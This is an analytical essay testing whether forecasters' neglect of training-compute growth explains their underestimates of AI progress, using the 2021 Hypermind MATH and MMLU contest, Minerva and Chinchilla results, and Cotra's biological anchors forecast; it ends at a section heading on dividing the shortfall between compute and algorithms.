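# Evidence against compute neglect as the main cause of AI forecast misses

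## What the compute explanation says and how to test it

Between 2020 and 2022, AI researchers and professional forecasters published many predictions about how quickly AI would improve, and a good number proved too low within a year or two. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, reviewed the record and found that both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) had underestimated the language models of 2022 and 2023. The best-known miss was on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for secondary-school students, where the top score in June 2022 was nearly four times the forecast.

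A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train it. Training compute grew very fast in these years, and so did spending on it. One popular account, the compute explanation, is that AI forecasts were too low mainly because forecasters overlooked that growth.

### The case for the compute explanation

Nobody seriously disputes that training compute has grown quickly. *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the compute used to train notable and frontier models rose four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and by Epoch AI's estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, which is roughly 70 times as much. Someone who expected computing power to follow Moore's law, doubling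 every two years, would have predicted less than a threefold increase over that period.

The growth was also fairly easy to foresee. Epoch AI extended a trend of four- to fivefold growth a year from GPT-3 and projected between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-4. This makes the method look a little better than it should, because the growth rate came from data that included the later models. With only the data from before GPT-3, the same approach gives growth of three- to sevenfold a year, depending on which models are counted. The estimate for GPT-4 still falls within the much wider range of compute that those rates project.

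Forecasts of training costs are also evidence for compute neglect, and about as direct as such evidence gets. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Yet Cotra reported that both experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million. Cotra thought a run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025, and said that both groups seemed to be "massively underestimating future spending on training runs".

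The second part of the case is that performance follows compute. Epoch AI calls compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes a trillionfold rise in the training compute of frontier models since 2010 in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026). He writes that "everything else in AI follows this core fact" and argues that people failed to see it coming because human intuition is suited to linear change. In Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites the MATH miss as a warning and advises, "If you keep being surprised by AI capabilities, just start counting the OOMs." An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

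The compute explanation has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that neglect of compute caused some of the forecast error, which is hard to deny given those tournament forecasts of spending. The strong version is that it caused most of the error, so a forecaster with the right compute figures would have been roughly right about AI. If the strong version is true, forecasters can easily correct most of the error by tracking data centres and budgets. If it is false, even people who track them closely will go on being surprised.

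### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

A language model's training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen on the way forward through the network, and about four happen on the way back, when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³, operations. The formula counts tokens regardless of quality, so a page of spam takes as much compute as a page of worked mathematics.

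Compute is only one reason that models improve. Another is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches last year's best model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The usual measurements don't separate better algorithms from better data, so they include gains from both. Researchers multiply the efficiency gain (A) by the training compute (C) to get effective compute, E = A × C, as a post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* explains.

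How much of the growth in E is due to each factor? Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2014 and 2023 A grew about 22,000-fold and C about a millionfold, which makes E grow 22-billion-fold. One cannot divide up a product by subtraction, but logarithms turn it into a sum. The base-10 logarithm of 22,000 is about 4.3 and that of a million is 6, for a total of 10.3. Compute therefore supplied 6 parts in 10.3, or 58 percent, and algorithms the other 42 percent. (Ho and colleagues warn that the 22,000 is an extrapolation, and that no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large.)

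This works for effective compute, but most forecasts are about other things, such as test scores, which do not rise by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of problems. With more compute alone it would solve 20 percent, with better methods alone 15 percent, and with both 50 percent. If compute comes first, it adds 10 points and the methods add 30. If the methods come first, they add 5 points and compute adds 35. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it assigns 22.5 points to compute and 17.5 to methods, which sum to the 40 points gained.

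Ho and colleagues applied the same procedure to how well language models predict text, and attributed 60–95 percent of the improvement to scaling models and datasets, and 5–40 percent to algorithms. Their figures cover only pre-training, the main run on general text. They exclude post-training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which became increasingly important. Some methods also save more compute the larger the training run, so A depends on C and the two can't be cleanly separated, even by averaging.

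A defender of the compute explanation can use that dependence as an argument. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give what is probably its strongest formal version in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure performance by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. They assume that time horizon depends on A × C, and that A improves through experiments, which themselves use compute. If compute is the only scarce input to research, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which under these assumptions implies that their growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the rate of progress, including algorithmic progress.

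The argument depends on the assumption that compute is the only input to research, which Whitfill and colleagues themselves call contestable. When they add researchers' labour as a second input, strict proportionality holds only if labour grows at a similar pace. They also tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their algorithms. The logarithm of time horizon rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. That is decent evidence that more compute improves performance when algorithms stay the same, although they inferred many of those time horizons from other benchmarks and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

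The OOMs in Aschenbrenner's advice are OOMs of *effective* compute. Situational Awareness estimates that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times more training compute than GPT-2 and had a further 10- to 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and it describes algorithmic progress as "dramatically underrated". Suleyman likewise says that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Someone who failed to count these OOMs might have missed the algorithmic ones. In the compute explanation, "compute" therefore has to mean C alone. If it also covered A, the explanation would come close to saying that forecasters were too low because they expected too little of everything, which is true but explains little.

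### Share of progress and share of error

Even if Ho and colleagues are right that compute accounts for most of the progress in language models, it need not account for most of the forecast error. A forecaster can fully anticipate the growth in compute and still miss because a smaller cause of progress was unexpected.

Say that over some period training compute grows 100-fold and efficiency 10-fold. Effective compute grows 1,000-fold, and compute's share of the progress, in logarithms, is two-thirds. Now take two forecasters:

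- Anna expects 100-fold growth in compute and no gain in efficiency. Her forecast is 100-fold, too low by a factor of 10, and compute explains none of the error.
- Ben expects 10-fold growth in compute and a 10-fold gain in efficiency. His forecast is also 100-fold, also too low by a factor of 10, and compute explains all of it.

Anna and Ben made identical forecasts with identical misses, so no study of where progress came from could tell their mistakes apart. That would require knowing what each of them believed.

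A forecaster can also be right about both quantities and wrong about which abilities they will produce. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters anchor on the abilities AI already has and so miss the ones it has yet to acquire. Erdil's example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or question answering. Erdil attributes the new abilities to both scaling and algorithmic progress, so the argument allows that compute mattered. But even if someone reading the table in 2016 had known the compute budgets of 2025, they probably would not have deduced from them that AI would write software.

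We can separate these mistakes by giving the forecaster the true compute, leaving every other belief unchanged, and seeing how much error remains. Statisticians have long done something similar. *Forecasting with regression*, from Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's textbook, distinguishes a genuine forecast from an "ex post" one, which uses the values that the inputs actually took. Comparing the two shows whether the error came from a bad guess about the inputs or from the model that links inputs to results. The model must not use the outcomes it is supposed to predict, so in the AI case the forecaster gets the true compute but no hindsight about how much a given amount of compute would achieve.

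Wrong inputs were a large part of the problem with some past climate projections. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) re-examined 17 projections from models dating from 1970 to 2007. After they accounted for the difference between the expected and actual forcings (outside influences on the climate, such as carbon dioxide), 14 of the 17 were consistent with the warming that followed. If the strong version of the compute explanation is right, AI forecasts should likewise be close to correct once someone corrects their compute assumptions.

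Suppose a forecaster predicted a score of 20 percent, the real score was 50, and the forecaster would have predicted 26 if they had known the true compute. Correcting the compute estimate removes 6 of the 30 points of error, so that estimate accounts for a fifth of the miss and the forecaster's other beliefs account for the rest.

Such an exercise could support or weaken the compute explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, concludes that correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's own 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive very close to present expectations. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports the effect of putting the 2022 tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's model of AI timelines. The low forecasts for spending growth changed the output most, followed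 closely by those for algorithmic progress. This result favours the compute explanation, although it comes from comparing two sets of assumptions with each other, not with what happened.

The test has weaknesses. Most forecasters gave a number and no model, so one has to reconstruct how they thought scores responded to compute, either from their written reasons or from the trends available at the time. The result also depends on the order of correction. In the problem set example, more compute was worth 10 points on its own and 35 once the better methods were in place. Correcting compute alone credits it with only the smaller figure, which is unfair to the compute explanation when causes reinforce each other like this, so it is sensible to calculate the larger one too. Defenders of the compute explanation who accept the model of Whitfill and colleagues will also object to leaving the other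 beliefs unchanged, since on their view anyone who foresaw the compute should have foreseen the better algorithms it would make possible. That objection is fair for a forecaster who held this view at the time, but it is less clear what it shows about one who did not.

Three kinds of evidence count against the strong version of the compute explanation. Some forecasters expected compute to grow fast, and their forecasts were still too low. Much of the progress came from better algorithms, data and training methods, which a person with perfect compute figures could easily have missed. The largest rise in spending came after the surprising results, so it could not have produced them.

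## The 2021 contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

The MATH forecast that was far too low came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched with his research group in August 2021. The contest is a good test of the compute explanation because the forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH also answered questions about compute, and because Google published enough detail about the record-setting model to separate the effect of scale from the effects of data and method.

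### The forecasts and the results

Participants forecast on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. For each of four benchmarks, they predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions, from school to professional level) tested language models. Something Something v2 tested the recognition of actions in short videos. The fourth benchmark measured robustness, meaning how well image classifiers cope with pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, after someone has altered them slightly to fool the classifier.

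The contest offered $30,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the four benchmarks and each of two questions about compute. Participants gave probability distributions as well as best guesses. The crowd's best guesses for June 2022 and the actual results were as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
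| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Both language results fell outside the crowd's 90 percent range. The MATH forecast had not seemed cautious in 2021, when the record was 6.9 percent. The crowd expected the record to nearly double within a year and to pass 50 percent by 2025, a figure Steinhardt found "wild". When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model's ability.

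Google published the 50.3 percent result on the day the question closed. The best published score until then was 6.9 percent, so the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high a day earlier. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on one result. But the timing doesn't explain the crowd's miss for June 2023. In 2021 the crowd predicted 21 percent for that date, and the record by then was 69.6 percent, as Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in*.

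The design of Hypermind's contest may have caused some of the error. The average payout was only about $20 per participant for each benchmark and year, a weak incentive. The interface also capped how wide a distribution participants could enter on some questions, so they could not always express how unsure they were. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that his 90 percent range would have included the MMLU result if the interface had been better. He did not think a better interface would have fixed his MATH forecast.

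Steinhardt checked this separately by paying about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH record for 2026. Their tool let them enter any distribution, so the interface did not limit their forecast. The 2022 result fell at around the 75th percentile of that forecast, which means that these well-paid forecasters saw about a 75% chance that the record would still be lower in 2026.

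The crowd overestimated progress on robustness and was close on video, so it didn't underestimate progress on everything. This is only weak evidence about the role of compute, because a defender of the compute explanation can reasonably argue that language models received most of the new compute and that robustness may not benefit much from it anyway.

### What the crowd expected of compute

The contest's two other questions asked how much compute different countries and organisations would use. Lifland posted his own answers at the time and compared them with the crowd's. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. The crowd was more confident than Lifland that this rate would hold or nearly hold. The crowd also expected China's largest training runs to be bigger than America's by 2025, although America's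 were about six times as large when the forecasts were made.

Compute that doubles every three and a half months grows almost elevenfold a year, more than twice the four- to fivefold rate that Epoch AI has measured. Over the four years of the contest, compute would have grown about 13,000-fold, compared with 250- to 600-fold at the measured rate. The forecast for China was also too high. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest Chinese models at the end of 2024, took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out almost two years earlier.

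The fast rate of compute growth, which implies sevenfold growth over the ten months between the forecasts and the first results, was about right. The largest language model with published training details was GPT-3 at the start of that period and Google's PaLM at the end, and PaLM used about eight times as much compute. The crowd took fast compute growth seriously and still predicted 12.7 percent on MATH.

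This argument has gaps. The people who answered the compute questions were not necessarily the ones who moved the MATH forecast, and someone can believe that compute will grow elevenfold a year without using that belief when guessing a test score. But a person who does that already expects the growth in compute and has failed to see what it would lead to, so better compute figures wouldn't help them.

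Lifland's forecasts fit the compute explanation better than the crowd's do. He doubted that companies could keep increasing their spending so quickly, and he also predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. If his doubts about spending lowered his other forecasts, compute explains part of his error. But in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he wrote that on both benchmarks he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. He also thought he had given too little weight to how often scores rise fast after a new language benchmark comes out. In July 2022, Steinhardt considered poor incentives, the interface and the choice of forecasters as possible reasons for the misses, but did not mention compute or spending. People can misjudge why they were wrong, so I would not rely heavily on either account.

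### How Minerva reached 50 percent

The record-setting model was Minerva, which Google built from PaLM, its general language model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes the two additions. First, Google took PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and trained each further on a collection that was 95 percent technical text, drawn from scientific papers and from web pages cleaned in a way that kept the formulas intact. Second, it used majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions to the same problem and the most common final answer counts as its answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually very few to get it right, so correct solutions tend to agree on the same answer.

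The table gives the MATH scores. The last column gives estimated training compute, using the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens. The token count is the roughly 780 billion tokens of PaLM's original training plus the extra technical ones.

| Size | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting | Minerva's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 4.9 × 10²² FLOP |
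| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Every PaLM model scored below the forecast of 12.7 percent, and every Minerva model scored above it. The largest PaLM was trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but scored only 8.8 percent. Someone who had known in 2021 how large PaLM would be, and what score that size alone would achieve, would have had reason to lower the crowd's forecast.

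Further training the largest model on 26 billion tokens added about 3 percent to its compute and 24.8 points to its score. Before that training, the largest PaLM had used almost nine times as much compute as the middle-sized one and scored 4.4 points higher. On that trend, training on ordinary text with another 3 percent of compute would have added less than a tenth of a point.

The smallest Minerva model is perhaps the hardest case to explain by compute neglect. It was trained with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, yet it beat the forecast with a single answer per problem and scored twice the forecast with voting. OpenAI had released GPT-3 more than a year before the contest opened, so training runs of this size were already publicly known.

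The middle-sized model allows a closer comparison because it used almost the same training compute as GPT-3. It scored 43.4 percent with voting. If training runs had stopped growing in May 2020 and researchers had still found these methods, the MATH score could have reached 43.4 percent, leaving 30.7 of the 37.6 points of error. The growth in compute since GPT-3 added the other 6.9 points, or 18 percent of the miss. That figure is probably somewhat too low, because Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model "highly undertrained" on technical text compared with the smaller ones. More training on that text might have widened its lead.

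Lewkowycz and colleagues found that fine-tuning PaLM on MATH's own training problems, an ordinary technique in 2021, improved its score significantly, so PaLM's 8.8 percent understates what scale could do with methods that forecasters already knew. OpenAI's general model davinci-002 also beat the forecast, scoring 19.1 percent in the same tests without Minerva's data or voting. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models of that generation were trained with about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the largest PaLM's total. If the estimate is right, compute can't explain why davinci-002 scored more than twice as high as PaLM. A likelier reason seems to be that OpenAI had trained it on a good deal of computer code and on following instructions.

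### Dividing the gain between scale and data

A defender of the compute explanation can fairly object that the extra data was worth much more to a large model than to a small one. The Shapley value takes account of this by averaging over both orders. Start with the smallest PaLM, at 1.5 percent, and end with the largest Minerva, at 33.6 percent, leaving voting aside:

- If scale comes first, it adds 7.3 points (from 1.5 to 8.8). If it comes after the data, it adds 19.5 (from 14.1 to 33.6). The average is 13.4 points.
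- If the technical data comes first, it adds 12.6 points (from 1.5 to 14.1). If it comes after scale, it adds 24.8 (from 8.8 to 33.6). The average is 18.7 points.

Scale therefore accounts for about 42 percent of the 32.1-point gain and data for 58 percent, though 12.2 points of the gain appear only when scale and data are combined. The two data steps aren't quite the same, since the smallest model trained on 164 billion further tokens and the largest on only 26 billion.

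With voting also in place, going from the smallest model to the largest adds 24.9 points, from 25.4 to 50.3. That is two-thirds of the forecast error and the strongest support for the compute explanation in these results. But the smallest model had only a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and the growth that forecasters could have overlooked in 2021 began at GPT-3's level, so the middle-sized model is a better starting point. From there, the same calculation gives 5.2 points for scale and 24.0 for data.

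These are shares of progress rather than of the forecast error, so compute could still explain the whole error if the crowd had foreseen the technical data and the voting but expected compute to stand still. There is no sign that it did. Someone who expected a GPT-3-sized model to reach 43 percent would be unlikely to forecast 12.7 percent, and the crowd's answers on compute suggest that it expected compute to grow.

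The table also cannot show what would have happened without PaLM. Google's researchers may have collected all that mathematical text only because they had a very large model to train on it. In that case, compute helped produce the gain that the split attributes to data. This suspicion is reasonable, but the small model's score shows that the data was useful at modest scale too.

### Does voting count as compute?

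Voting over 64 solutions takes about 64 times as much computing power per question as writing one. This is inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers, so one could argue that forecasters did overlook compute, but of a different kind.

The amounts of compute are tiny, however. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates. Lewkowycz and colleagues limited the prompt to 1,024 tokens and each solution to 512. Even if the largest model reprocessed the prompt for each of its 64 solutions per question, answering all 5,000 test questions would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02 percent of its training compute. A forecaster who tracked data centres and budgets would not have noticed such a small amount.

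How the model uses the extra solutions also matters more than their number. When Lewkowycz and colleagues chose among the same solutions by how probable the model rated each one, the results were significantly worse than with voting, though both methods took about as much compute. Going beyond 64 solutions hardly helped, since 64 already gave 97 percent of the accuracy they got from very large numbers. So most of the improvement comes from the idea of voting. Even if voting is counted as compute, the largest Minerva model scored 33.6 percent with a single answer, more than two and a half times the forecast.

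### Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU

Chinchilla, which DeepMind announced in March 2022, held the MMLU record that June. It allows an unusually clean comparison with Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, because DeepMind used the same amount of compute for both but divided it differently between parameters and training tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rough formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, but by DeepMind's more exact count they are equal.

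Gopher scored 60 percent on MMLU and Chinchilla about 67.5. Before Chinchilla, developers had mostly used additional compute to add parameters and kept the amount of training text about the same. DeepMind trained several hundred smaller models to find the best balance between the two, and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. By that standard, Gopher was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on.

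The crowd had forecast 57.1 percent. Of the 10.4-point miss, 7.5 points are the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, which forecasters could not have predicted from training compute. The remaining 2.9 points are the amount by which Gopher beat the forecast, and more compute may have helped with those. Gopher used about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3, which had scored 44 percent. A 16-point rise from so small an increase suggests that better training text accounted for much of that gain too.

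Chinchilla's recipe is certainly a discovery about scaling, and so it supports people who take scaling seriously, but the amount of compute stayed the same.

### The 2023 results

Compute explains the forecast miss a year later much better. When Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, far outside the distribution that Hypermind's forecasters had settled on by August 2022. Steinhardt attributed the gain mainly to scaling up. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 using a plain prompt with five example questions, without special training for the test, a new prompting technique or any way to look things up.

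The Minerva tests make this plausible, because they include the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where scale mattered far more than it did on MATH. The smallest PaLM scored 22.0 percent there, no better than guessing, and the largest scored 58.7. With the technical data, the smallest model scored 35.6 and the largest 63.9. The Shapley split attributes 32.5 points of the gain to scale, more than three-quarters of the total, and 9.4 to data. MMLU tests broad factual knowledge, much of which large models can learn from ordinary text. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as the largest PaLM. A forecaster who had known that in July 2022, and had looked at how PaLM improved with size, would have had good reason to forecast well above 72.5 percent.

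So the growth in compute probably accounts for a large part of this miss, perhaps most of it. The exact share is hard to estimate because OpenAI published very little about how it trained GPT-4, and Steinhardt suspected that its training text contained a larger share of mathematics than Chinchilla's. The Hypermind forecast was also low for reasons unrelated to future compute. Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla, both already public, would give 74.2 percent. One contest participant thought that Hypermind's forecasters were less well informed than others, and recalled that the site displayed the current record next to the question, which may have drawn unsure people towards it. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did much better at about the same time.

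The MATH record rose from 50.3 to 69.6 percent over the same year, when OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to solve mathematics problems. Steinhardt treated this as a gain of 18 points (it is slightly more than 19) and guessed at how it broke down:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| A better balance of parameters and tokens, as in Chinchilla | 4 |
| A larger model than Minerva | 5 |
| More training data | 2 |
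| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 8 |
| Less fine-tuning on mathematical text than Minerva had | −1 |

For the largest item, the researchers had the model solve practice problems step by step, then trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. They only wanted it to lay out its steps in a consistent format. Steinhardt suspected that the training also made it more accurate, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on simpler word problems from 74 to 82 percent.

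A larger model and more data both require more training compute, so compute accounts for 7 of the 18 points, or 39 percent. Including the 4 points for better balance would raise that to 11, or 61 percent, but I would credit those 4 to methods, since Chinchilla gained from a better balance without additional compute. The researchers also had a better way than voting to choose among solutions. It added about 10 more points but didn't count towards the record because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded.

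Steinhardt's breakdown is guesswork, as he made clear, but his own forecast gives it some support. In July 2022 he listed where he expected improvements on MATH to come from, mostly methods such as better ways to combine answers, more fine-tuning and better prompting. He allowed about 4 points for a better-balanced PaLM, which he thought unlikely to appear, and a couple more for a larger model. He gave too little weight to scale and forgot that larger models usually train on more data too. Even so, the result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated the year's progress.

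## The biological anchors forecast, which expected compute to grow fast

The participants in the 2021 contest may not have used their views on compute when they forecast test scores, but Ajeya Cotra forecast AI almost entirely from growth in compute. Cotra wrote the forecast in 2020 while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its median estimate was that by about 2050 someone would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By early 2026, when Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast for Astral Codex Ten, most estimates for human-level AI lay between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra did not overlook compute, so if the forecast was too slow, something else was probably a large part of the reason.

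### How the model works

Cotra split the problem into two questions: how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and when someone could afford that much.

AI research alone could not answer the first question, so Cotra turned to the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report that there are several ways to count this, which Cotra called anchors. The evolution anchor counts all the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons. The lifetime anchor counts only what one brain does from birth to age 32. The genome anchor assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

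The other three anchors assume an ordinary neural network about as powerful as a brain. They differ in the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. That feedback comes almost at once when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take weeks when it is learning to run a research project.

| Anchor | Median compute required | Weight |
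|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent probability to all of these anchors being too low. Even the lifetime anchor is about 30,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.

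For the second question, Cotra extended three trends:

- **Price.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.
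- **Algorithmic progress.** The compute needed for a given level of performance would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit. Both the pace and the limit depended on the anchor.

In a rough calculation for 2050, the price of compute has halved ten times since 2025 and spending has reached its ceiling, about $500 billion if the American economy grows 3 percent a year. That money buys about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms have improved 1.3-fold a year since 2020, they are about 2,600 times as efficient, so this compute is equivalent to 5 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That lies between the medians for the middle and the longest horizon, near the middle of Cotra's range. Cotra's full calculation gave a 47 percent chance of transformative AI before 2050 and a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

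Two years later the median was 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) listed the reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance. The first was that AI able to automate most of AI research might be enough, because it could then speed up everything else. Cotra had also come to think that such a system would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, which made the shorter horizons more plausible. Both changes reduced the compute required. The last reason was a correction to the 2020 price of compute, because a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much as Cotra had assumed.

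### The forecast of compute for 2025

The billion-dollar training run that Cotra forecast did not happen on time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of all its released models. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to show that the most expensive training run known as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Cotra's forecast was in 2020 dollars, and Grok 4 cost roughly $400 million in those dollars. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about two and a half, whereas neglecting the growth of spending would have made it too low.

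The forecast of compute itself was even better. One billion dollars at Cotra's assumed price for 2025 buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in large training runs typically achieve something like 35 to 45 percent of their peak speed, which gives 3 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Well under half the money bought almost as much compute because a dollar went two to two and a half times as far as Cotra had assumed. (That also suggests that the tenfold correction of 2022 was too large.)

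The compute explanation has more support after 2025. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double only every two years from then on, or grow about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so they don't show that spending on the largest training run is growing as fast. Still, they make a slowdown to 1.4-fold look unlikely for the next year or two.

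### Where the figure for algorithmic progress came from

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute newer designs needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the neural network boom in 2012. They retrained later models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1 percent. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. They calculated each model's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection.

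The most efficient model was EfficientNet-b0, from 2019. It needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it took 44 times less compute. Over seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

This number is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A small change to the training schedule often improved the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown were also unsure how well the trend would generalize to other tasks. They found faster gains in Go, the video game Dota and machine translation, which is the closest of the three to what language models do.

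Cotra then adjusted for slower progress, lengthening the halving time from 16 months to between 2 and 3.5 years. The reasons were sensible. An older survey of six fields by the researcher Katja Grace seemed consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra also argued that researchers could work directly on a well-defined benchmark like ImageNet, but could not measure progress towards a transformative model that did not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language.

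"I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," Cotra wrote in the report, adding that this component of the model had received the least thought. At least two people questioned the algorithmic forecast at the time or soon after. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist warned readers about it in particular. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data.

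The growth record up to 2018 helps explain why algorithmic progress got so little attention. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest experiments had grown 7.5-million-fold since 2012, while training compute alone had grown 300,000-fold, which leaves a 25-fold gain from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for four-fifths of the growth. Anyone who studied that record in 2020 had good reason to spend most of their time on compute and make only a hasty forecast of algorithmic progress.

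Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the figure proved too low because matching AlexNet was an easy target. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and hard tasks at the frontier.

### Dividing the shortfall between compute and algorithms

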